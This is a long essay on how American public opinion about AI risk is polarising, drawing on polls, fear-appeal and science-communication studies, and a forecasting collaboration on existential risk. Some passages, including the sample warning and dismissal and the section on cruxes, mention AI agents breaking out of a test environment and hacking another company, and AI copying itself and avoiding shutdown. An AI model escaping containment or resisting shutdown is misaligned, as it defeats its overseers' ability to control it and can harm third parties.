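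In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 percent of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, but people who dislike AI will also tend to avoid it, which would produce the same gap. Adults under 30 used AI more than those over 65, yet they were much gloomier about it.

A person's income may matter more than how often they use AI. In April 2025, 60 percent of people in households with incomes above $200,000 expected AI to do them more good than harm, while 59 percent of those in households below $50,000 expected more harm (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). Both groups could hear the same warnings, but richer people have more savings to fall back on if AI disrupts their work and are more likely to own shares in companies that profit from it.

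In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. Much of the public's fear is therefore about people, and warnings about uncontrollable machines can hardly have created that fear on their own.

Most people don't trust the executives, which makes it less likely that executives simply talked the public into being afraid. But distrust can also make a warning more effective. When a company says its own product might be dangerous, even someone who thinks its executives are dishonest may believe the warning. The conservatives in the July groups evidently didn't reason this way, but the liberals may have.

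Researchers could do much more to separate these causes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* found that only 12.4 percent of 251 studies of public attitudes to AI used survey experiments, and that hardly any dealt with artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks). An experiment could give some people an executive's warning, others an account of a real break-in, and others a forecast of job losses, then ask everyone the same questions again a month later.

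## How a new technology becomes a partisan issue

In 2023, YouGov found that 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent.

### Party cues and cultural cognition

Hardly anyone has time to study AI, vaccines and energy policy well enough to judge them alone, so people rely on sources they trust. A party cue is a signal from party leaders or partisan media about which side of an issue their supporters belong on. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen tested how strong such cues can be by showing American students either a generous welfare policy or a strict one. Without party labels, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When he told them which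 party backed a policy, they mostly followed their party, even against their usual views, and believed they had judged the policy on its content.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan studies a related process that can start without a party leader. In what he calls cultural cognition, people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their groups. One person's opinion of nuclear power has almost no effect on energy policy, but that person can lose the respect of friends by holding an opinion they reject. Kahan contrasts "hierarchical individualists", who respect traditional authority and want people to look after themselves, with "egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and collective responsibility. The first group tends to doubt warnings about industry, which are often used to justify restrictions on business.

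In 2009 Kahan and his colleagues reported an experiment on nanotechnology, which is engineering with particles a few billionths of a metre across. They surveyed more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it. Among those who gave their opinion straight away, about 60 percent of both cultural groups, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, thought its benefits would outweigh its risks. Among those who first read a short, balanced account of the benefits and risks, more than 80 percent of the hierarchical individualists thought so, but fewer than 30 percent of the egalitarian communitarians did.

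This result is uncomfortable for anyone who hopes that balanced information will bring people together. But nanotechnology did not become a party issue in the years that followed. People who are ready to divide over a technology may not do so if no politician or campaigner gives them a reason to think about it.

### Vaccines, stem cells and modified food

Kahan's best comparison is between the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV), two sexually transmitted viruses that can cause cancer. US health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants in 1991, and most states later required it for school or childcare with little political argument. The HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, at first only for girls and young women, and its maker, Merck, lobbied states to make it compulsory for schoolgirls. The governor of Texas ordered this in 2007, but the legislature overruled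 him. Kahan argues that parents had mostly heard about the hepatitis B vaccine from their doctors, while many first heard of the HPV vaccine from news about a political fight.

The vaccines also differed in other ways. For example, vaccinating 11-year-old girls may make parents think about sex, which vaccinating babies doesn't. Kahan's team therefore ran an experiment in which more than 1,500 adults read arguments for and against the HPV vaccine from invented experts, whose appearance and publications suggested particular values. Readers divided more when the experts took the sides their values would suggest, and less when the experts swapped sides. Since the arguments were the same, the experts' apparent values explain the difference.

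Embryonic stem cell research became partisan in a different way. Researchers hoped to use these cells, which can develop into any kind of tissue, to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. But obtaining them usually meant destroying an embryo a few days old, which drew the research into the dispute over abortion. Some Republicans who opposed abortion, such as Senator Orrin Hatch, still supported the research. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for it in 2001, Democrats campaigned on it in 2004, and Bush used his first veto in 2006 to block a bill that would have loosened his limits. The parties' supporters moved further apart on the issue during that decade.

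IVF clinics also discarded embryos during those years, yet IVF caused much less conflict between the parties. Moral objections to destroying embryos were evidently not enough to make a technology partisan. Editing embryos to enhance children could still become partisan, as stem cell research did, because research on it would also destroy embryos.

A fear can be widespread, and mistaken in the view of most experts, without becoming partisan. Fear of genetically modified food is an example. In Pew surveys from 2014, 88 percent of scientists in a large American scientific association said it was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. In 2016, about four in ten Republicans and four in ten Democrats told Pew it was worse for health than other food. Politicians from farming states in both parties supported the crops, and neither party made opposition to them a national cause.

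### Where AI stands

AI doesn't yet fit either pattern neatly. In a 2023 Pew survey, about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the shares were 50 and 51 percent. The gap closed because concern fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats.

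Meanwhile, Donald Trump had returned to the White House and embraced the AI industry. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the clearest sign that this affected partisan opinion. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, 61 percent of Republicans and 74 percent of Democrats did.

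Such a reversal doesn't have to come from blind loyalty. Someone who thinks the Trump administration is too close to AI companies has a reason to trust it less. But the reversal would be hard to explain by anything AI systems did in those two years, since Republicans and Democrats saw the same systems.

Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in their views of AI companies. Axios reports that in the 2026 Axios Harris poll, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic had only a 1-point gap, although it had warned loudly about AI and had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps many people had no firm view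 of Anthropic, because few used its chatbot, Claude. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 percent of adults said they used it in the February survey.

The widest recent partisan gap comes from an Economist/YouGov poll taken on 18–21 September 2026, just after Trump called the danger a hoax. Fifty-three percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

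### How the wording of a question changes the picture

Other polls from the same year show much more agreement between Democrats and Republicans. The table compares their answers in surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and YouGov (2026).

| Answer, and when the pollster asked | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for medical research (February–March) | 57% | 57% | 0 |
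| AI will be bad for the country (June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (May–June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security (June–July) | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| AI will be bad for the environment (June–July) | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

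The partisan gap is small when a question is about medicine or privacy, where neither party has a settled position on AI. It is much wider when the question mentions the environment or government regulation, because people can answer partly from views they already hold on those subjects.

The same result can also support two headlines. A journalist could accurately write that majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI, or that Democrats are 22 points more likely to want it.

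The size of the partisan gap also depends on which answers are counted. The 24-point gap in September is between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who called the risks "very serious." If, to use invented figures, another 35 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans had called them somewhat serious, then 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans would have considered them at least somewhat serious, a gap of 9 points.

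Some apparent agreement depends on what a poll question leaves out. A Fox News poll in December 2025 asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, including majorities in every group. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question left out the drawbacks of careful development and who would enforce it.

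Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, tested support for a more specific policy among almost 6,200 Americans. Each respondent heard about a congressional candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. Trump voters and Harris voters both preferred candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. The think tank behind the survey opposes letting federal law override state AI laws, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence of agreement than a question about care in general.

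Wording probably can't explain everything, though. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises a poll from the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, released on 8 October. Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that most people in both parties agreed, but about three-quarters of Democrats and only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A few months earlier, YouGov had found a gap of just 5 points on nearly the same question.

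Differences between the pollsters may explain some of that change. But the national figure had barely changed from the 63 percent in Gottfried and colleagues' February survey, so the parties may have moved apart without shifting the average.

Left and right don't have to disagree about AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found that left–right ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. How risky people thought AI was mattered much more. However, this result combines all seven countries, and only about a seventh of the respondents were from the United States, so it could hide a left–right divide there.

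*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that found division over the economics of AI. People who expected AI to replace workers wanted policies that delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining, and these beliefs tended to follow party lines. The researchers thought politicians could easily exploit the split.

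### Four triggers in state legislatures

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff look for the point at which lawmakers begin to divide. They name four possible triggers: how politicians define the problem, which policy tools they propose, which stakeholders speak up, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Only 129 offices in 44 states took part, about 2 percent, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented. With so few replies, the survey could easily miss a real difference of ten points between the parties.

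The parties mostly agreed when the problem was broad. For example, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. Agreement was harder once legislators described a risk in terms the parties already fought over. One example is a 2019 Idaho bill on software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, and the bill would have required proof that it was not. Opponents called this a solution in search of a problem.

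The sponsor, a Republican, then emphasised transparency, since nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. Legislators removed the requirement to prove an absence of bias but kept public access to the documents, even where a company might claim a trade secret. Idaho's Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously. The compromise meant that people who cared mainly about bias lost the part of the bill that dealt with it directly.

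Republicans who supported the bill also had an industry to side with. The bail industry loses business when courts release defendants without bail, so it had a reason to want restrictions on software that might encourage this, and its trade association helped to draft the bill. In Colorado two years later, insurers opposed a bill on AI in insurance while civil rights and consumer groups supported it, and legislators voted along party lines.

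**Lawmakers divide over policy tools even when they agree about the problem.** Sixty-seven percent of the Democrats surveyed preferred formal government regulation of AI, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. In 2021, a small group of Republicans voted against a proposal to make some of these employers report applicants' race.

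How partisan an AI issue becomes depends partly on the policy area, because party loyalties differ between areas. Just over half of the Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, but only 18 percent of the Republicans did. For self-driving cars, 28 percent of the Democrats and 31 percent of the Republicans thought so. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for choosing the policy area where a proposal will meet least resistance. For example, Colorado's 2022 bill on facial recognition covered schools as well as the police, and won some Republican votes. Six academics also testified for it, so it isn't clear what helped most.

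These cases are all laws that passed, and none concerned superintelligence, but the triggers suggest why the alarm of September 2026 was easy to politicise. Losing control of AI is a new problem that is not associated with either party, which should make agreement easier. But a licensing agency or an enforced slowdown would give the federal government more power, and opponents could link the issue to competition with China, which Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were more likely than Democrats to consider important.

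### When cheap persuasion rewards a divided public

Politicians might also benefit from keeping the public divided. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which a ruling elite chooses between two policies and needs the support of at least half the public. The elite can pay to change people's minds, but larger shifts cost disproportionately more, and it doesn't know which policy it will want next time. In the model, polarisation means how close the public is to an even split.

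Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 70 percent of the public supports the policy the elite wants this year, and there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite next year. Getting its way next year is worth 200 units to the elite, and moving opinion by some number of points takes that number squared in units. If the elite does nothing now and then changes its mind, it will need to move opinion by 20 points, which takes 400 units. That is more than the 200 it would gain, so it won't try, and on average it can expect 100 units from next year.

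The elite could instead prepare by moving opinion about 7 points towards the other side now, and the remaining 13 next year if necessary. This would cost about 133 units on average, leaving 67, which is worse than doing nothing. But if AI halves the cost of persuasion, preparing costs 67 units and leaves 133. The elite then has a reason to shrink a majority that currently agrees with it, because an evenly split public costs little to tip either way.

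Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never moves opinion away from an even split. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the elite can persuade people in either direction at the same cost and expects its own wishes to change. When Kunievsky adds a rival elite that sometimes takes power, each side also has a reason to build a large majority that the other can't easily overturn, so cheaper persuasion can reduce polarisation.

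The United States is closer to the version of the model with two elites. The model also does not account for hostility, so a public split in half counts as fully polarised even if the two sides disagree politely. It shows that leaders could gain from division, but it is not evidence that any politician divided people over AI for this reason.

### Alarm, dismissal and party leadership

Alarm alone doesn't seem to divide the parties much. Between 2021 and 2023, Pew's measure of concern about AI rose from 31 to 46 percent among Democrats, and by a similar amount among Republicans. ChatGPT's release may have caused more of that rise than the warnings did, but the warnings didn't prevent concern from rising similarly in both parties.

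Opposition to data centres followed the same pattern in 2026. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys that year, the share who would oppose new ones in their area rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans. Republican opposition grew even though Trump was promoting the industry. A nearby data centre affects people's electricity bills and surroundings, which they can judge without guidance from a party.

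Dismissing the danger isn't inherently partisan either. Pinker, Newport and the socialist Richard Seymour all reject the extinction story, though their politics differ. But when Trump calls the danger a hoax, he associates that view with his party. This gives his supporters a reason to accept it, and his opponents a reason to reject it, that has nothing to do with AI.

Party leadership is therefore probably the strongest of the three influences, though most of the evidence is about timing. Trump's remarks in September can't have created the gap over extinction, because YouGov had already found in March that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about some technology ending the human race. His remarks may have widened the gap, but Democrats may also worry more because they distrust the people now in charge of regulating AI, and because liberals and conservatives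 get their news from different places.

Republican leaders don't all give voters the same cue on AI. Tech Brew (2025) describes growing conflict between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley, and reports that 99 senators voted against a moratorium that would have limited states' power to regulate AI. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has said that AI works "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". When Toscano and Stone showed voters the statement without his name, 44 percent agreed with it. As long as prominent Republicans talk like this, Republican voters can worry about AI without feeling that they have changed sides.

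## How to word risks and benefits

People who speak or write about AI can choose their own words, though they can't control what party leaders say. Much of the evidence on how to choose those words comes from health campaigns, whose organisers have long tried to frighten people out of smoking and drunk driving.

### How people react to a frightening message

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. The communication researcher Kim Witte developed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies the model to warnings about technology and the environment.

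In the model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or unlikely to affect them, they ignore the message. Witte says this is why the American public was indifferent to radon. Testing a home was cheap and simple, but few people thought the gas was a danger to them.

If the threat seems serious, people then consider whether the recommended remedy works and whether they can carry it out. Witte calls this perceived efficacy. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will probably start using it. Someone who has the same fear but thinks it is too late for sunscreen may try to reduce the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer, denying the danger, or deciding that whoever gave the warning is manipulating them.

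The size of a threat determines how strongly people react, and their confidence in a remedy determines whether they act on the danger or defend themselves against the fear. When that confidence is only moderate, a bigger threat makes people more willing to act, but beyond a certain point they give up.

On this model, some accusations of fear-mongering could be defensive reactions to a frightening message. But a critic may also have noticed that the evidence is weak, and we can't use the model to distinguish these cases based on the accusation alone. Witte even counts angry protests by people who live beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, which is odd because a protest might get the reactor closed.

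The model also applies to people who reassure. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, European authorities told the public that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43 percent about accident prevention and the effects of radioactivity.

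### What 248 samples show

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on fear appeals, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 61st percentile.

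Messages that said what people could do, or that doing it would work, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for messages without such a statement. This supports half of Witte's model, in that efficacy does seem to matter. But fear appeals that left it out still worked a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes mostly from comparing separate experiments, which also differed in other ways. Experiments that varied efficacy directly gave mixed results. In Chu's 1966 experiment, the effect rose from 0.36 to 0.52 to 1.71 as efficacy went from low to high. In a 2009 experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was 0.59 without an efficacy statement and 0.52 with one.

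In the 21 samples that allowed a fair test, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The estimate was imprecise, but it gives campaigners little reason to use the most frightening wording.

Some researchers remain sceptical of fear appeals, and changes in attitude don't always lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

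### Dangers that nobody can remove alone

These results apply only partly to superintelligence, because only 13 of the 248 samples concerned the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.45.

Most of the other messages recommended something people could do to protect themselves, such as getting vaccinated, but nobody can protect themselves from extinction in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would cut the risk from 10 to 5 percent, and that 100,000 letters to politicians would raise its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. Together, the letters would lower the risk by half a percentage point. Each letter would reduce its writer's risk by about 1 in 20 million, which is no reason to write if people care only about themselves. But with a world population of 8 billion, each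 letter would also save 400 lives on average, which might be a very good reason.

An honest campaigner would therefore describe efficacy in terms of what many people could achieve together, and would admit that the remedy might not work. Doctors know that vaccines work, but nobody has tested whether a licensing rule prevents extinction. A campaigner who promised that it would, just to keep people from despairing, would be misleading them. One-off actions may be the easiest to ask for, because in the meta-analysis fear appeals had about twice as much effect when they recommended something people had to do only once.

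Tannenbaum and colleagues also measured how well messages persuaded people, not how well they informed them. They counted a message as effective if it moved its audience towards the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was good. The average effect can also be positive when a message divides its audience. If half the audience moved 0.9 standard deviations towards the message and the other half moved 0.3 away from it, the average would be 0.3 towards it, but the audience would be more divided than before.

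### Warnings and corrections about politicised science

Speakers also have to decide how to respond when somebody dismisses their evidence as political. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, tested responses to this on 2,484 Americans. Half read about fracking, and half read about carbon nanotubes, tiny tubes that can help turn sunlight into electricity. Few people knew much about either.

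Some participants read only a favourable scientific finding. Others also read that politics nearly always colours scientific work and that it was therefore unclear whether to believe the evidence. For some groups, Bolsen and Druckman added a statement that scientists agreed on the technology's benefits and that people should not politicise it. This was a warning if it came before the political doubts and a correction if it came after. The table shows the share of participants who supported each technology, meaning they chose an answer above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

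| What participants read | Fracking | Carbon nanotubes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 22% |
| Scientific finding | 95% | 94% |
| Finding and political doubts | 4% | 17% |
| Warning, then finding and doubts | 95% | 95% |
| Finding and doubts, then correction | 20% | 32% |
| The same, after being told they would have to justify their opinion | 85% | 76% |

The warning completely cancelled out the doubts. The correction did much less, unless participants expected to have to justify their opinions. Bolsen and Druckman explain this by motivated reasoning: people tend to judge new information by whether it fits the opinion they already hold, but they are more even-handed when they have a reason to be accurate.

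The percentages exaggerate the effects, because people who know nothing about a technology tend to choose the midpoint, and a slight shift in favour then counts as support. Participants also gave their opinions straight after reading, with no politician or friend to argue the other side. The published results don't show whether people with different values became more divided, as happened when Kahan's team gave people a balanced account of nanotechnology.

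The warning worked whether or not it was true, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy it. Bolsen and Druckman told participants afterwards that the scientific consensus it described was debatable. The warning also made people less curious. Between 56 and 73 percent of those who had read the political doubts asked for more information, compared with 7 to 9 percent of those who had read only the favourable finding, and the warning reduced requests again.

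Experts have no consensus on superintelligence, and Bolsen and Druckman leave open what to do in such cases. Warning an audience in advance to ignore all critics of AI risk, or all believers in it, would treat an open question as settled. A narrower warning is fair, such as telling people that some will deny the 2026 break-ins even though the companies have admitted them. Asking people to justify their opinions is safer still, because it doesn't favour either side.

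For now, campaigners can trust tests of their wording on real people more than tests on chatbots. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments, including the one on fracking and nanotubes, with ten language models. The models' answers did not follow the human pattern. Many of the models were small or old, so newer ones may do better.

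### Stating uncertainty without losing trust

Speakers often leave out uncertainty because they fear it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

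Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the numbers by only 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced them. The vague sentence lowered trust in the numbers by 0.55 standard deviations and in their source by 0.21. When the topic was immigration, people reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way whatever they thought of immigrants. In a further test on the BBC News website, which surveyed 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust.

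Forecasts might be different, because people know the future is uncertain. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave some British participants a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

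*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that including a margin of error made health information seem less trustworthy in one version of a Norwegian trial. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant in an American one.

Hiding uncertainty can reduce trust later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed people a government announcement about a vaccine, then evidence that it worked less well than expected. According to Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, trust fell less among those whose first announcement had admitted uncertainty. Anyone who predicts catastrophe by a certain date, or promises that there won't be one, could lose trust in the same way.

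A range for the risk of extinction is somebody's judgement, whereas statisticians calculate a range for unemployment from a survey. A speaker who says "3 to 25 percent" should say where the figures come from, or the audience may take them for a measurement.

### Rewriting a warning and a dismissal

Suppose a campaigner writes, "AI is going to kill us all," and a critic replies, "AI doom is science fiction." Neither sentence gives a reader anything to check. Each would be much more useful if it stated the event, its probability, a date, the evidence, a remedy and what would change the speaker's mind. Here is the warning again, with invented figures:

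> I think there is about a 10 percent chance that AI systems nobody can control will kill nearly everyone by the end of 2036. That is my judgement, not a measurement, and I could understand a figure from 3 to 25 percent. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked another company, and OpenAI took weeks to learn of some of the hacks. This shows that developers can lose track of their systems, but not that later systems could kill everyone. I believe they could because I expect them to be far more capable, and nobody yet has a plan for controlling them. I want a regulator to be able to block any model that fails an independent containment test. If you agree, you could write to your representative. One letter won't decide it, but thousands might. I would halve my estimate if much more capable agents stayed inside properly secured tests until 2030.

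And the dismissal:

> I put the chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2036 at about 0.1 percent. That is also a judgement, and I would be surprised if the right figure were above 1 percent. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but OpenAI had turned off safeguards and left them a route to the internet. Nobody has explained to me how such a system would go from breaking into computers to killing billions of people while it still needs people to make its chips and run its power stations. I want companies to secure their tests and report every break-in, which would be worth doing even if I am right. I would raise my estimate to about 1 percent if agents broke out with the safeguards on while attentive staff were trying to stop them.

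The short versions left the two speakers little to discuss except each other's honesty. In the long versions, they agree about what happened in July, want compatible rules, and care whether secure tests can contain more capable agents.

The critic and the campaigner might never agree on a number. If the breakout the critic describes were ten times likelier in a world where AI is going to kill nearly everyone than in one where it isn't, then by Bayes' rule, seeing it happen would raise the critic's estimate from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent and the campaigner's from 10 percent to about 53 percent. But both estimates would have risen for the same reason, and each person could see why the other's had changed.

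A 150-word statement is too long for a placard. If there is room for only one sentence, the event, the probability and the date are the parts to keep: "I think there is a 1 in 10 chance that AI kills nearly everyone by 2036." The rest can go wherever the reader would look next.

The same method works for predictions about enhancement. "Designer babies will split humanity in two" could become:

> I think there is a 20 percent chance that by 2060 rich parents will be able to buy gene editing that gives their children a large advantage at school. Nobody can do this now, because intelligence depends on thousands of genes. If it becomes possible and safe, I want public health services to offer it to everyone. I would lower my estimate to 5 percent if no trial had produced a measurable gain by 2045.

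Asking for a probability doesn't make sense for every objection. Habermas's objection that parents should not design their children, for example, is a moral claim. Someone who shares his view should say so, give the reason, and say which cases they would exempt, as he did with healing.

### Whether calm wording understates the danger

Someone who believes everyone may soon die could reasonably object that measured language is misleading. Coxon made a similar complaint about how AI executives talk to the press. People may also ignore a real danger if it doesn't seem serious to them, as the response to radon shows.

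Calm wording need not make the danger sound small. "A 1 in 10 chance that nearly everyone dies within ten years" is calm and also terrifying. If an audience hears "10 percent" as "probably fine", the speaker can add that nobody would board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing, which is a fair comparison because the odds are the same. Speakers who are frightened can say so too, since it is true and helps show how seriously they take their own estimate.

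Shouting a one-word warning is right when a kitchen is on fire, because the people upstairs have little time and know what to do. A warning about the next ten years leaves time for a few more sentences, and most listeners don't know what to do. The main drawback of calm wording is probably that it gets less attention, since bad news attracts clicks and a careful paragraph may reach fewer people than an alarming line. Some campaigners will think the larger audience is worth using alarming language, but they are likely to lose credibility if the date they gave passes and nothing happens, whereas somebody who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can point out that they always thought survival was more likely.

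### Whether balance favours weak claims

Treating a warning and a dismissal alike can make a weak claim look as good as a strong one. This happens when a journalist invites one expert from each side. If 95 of 100 specialists hold one view and 5 hold the other, a debate between one from each side makes the field look evenly split. It can also lower trust in all the experts. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease, in which sources lost more credibility when experts contradicted each other than when they agreed that the matter was uncertain.

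A journalist can ask both sides the same questions without giving them equal time or assuming that their answers are equally good. Someone who claims that vaccines contain microchips will have no credible evidence, and probably no answer about what would change their mind, and the journalist can report that without discussing the claim further.

When most experts agree, it helps to say how many do, though this won't persuade everyone. Gretton and Mastroianni cite a study by Aklin and Urpelainen in which greater agreement among experts raised support for a policy among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among people who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. On superintelligence, informed people's estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so giving only one side's estimate would be misleading.

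## Forms of discussion that bring opponents together

Careful wording gives opponents something to discuss, but most of them never meet. When researchers have brought them together, specialists have mostly kept their opinions and learned where they differ, while ordinary voters have changed their minds much more.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023. The eleven "concerned" participants were specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them, and the rest came through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records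 in forecasting tournaments.

They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and by video call. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant 31. The table shows each group's median forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
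| The same (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats humans at over 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups hardly converged on existential catastrophe, and many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their forecasts. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed, since the institute found that each group could summarise the other's case well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics had left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

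The last three rows are more surprising. The sceptics expected very capable AI this century and thought severe harm, which included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, was fairly likely in the end. They mainly disagreed with the concerned group about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would acquire dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents when they arrived.

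The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change people's minds the most. They wanted ones that would be answered by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were a weak crux. Even one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points.

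An invented example helps explain why the expected effect is so small. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20 percent and thinks there is an even chance that testers will find a dangerous ability by 2030. She would raise her estimate to 25 percent if they found it and lower it to 15 percent if they didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 percent and would move to 1 percent if testers found the ability. If they don't find it, the gap between the two shrinks from about 20 points to 15. If they do, both estimates rise, the sceptic's tenfold, but the gap grows to 24 points.

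The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The break-ins of 2026 fall short of an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown, but they are close enough to make it worth asking the same 22 people again.

One commenter on the institute's post was harsher, writing that if a long argument fails to move intelligent people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign the argument isn't good enough. This would be more convincing if superforecasters had been better than specialists at predicting AI. The institute later checked forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, taken from an earlier, larger tournament on existential risks. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI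 progress. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says the institute will then check whether good medium-term forecasters hold different views on long-term risk.

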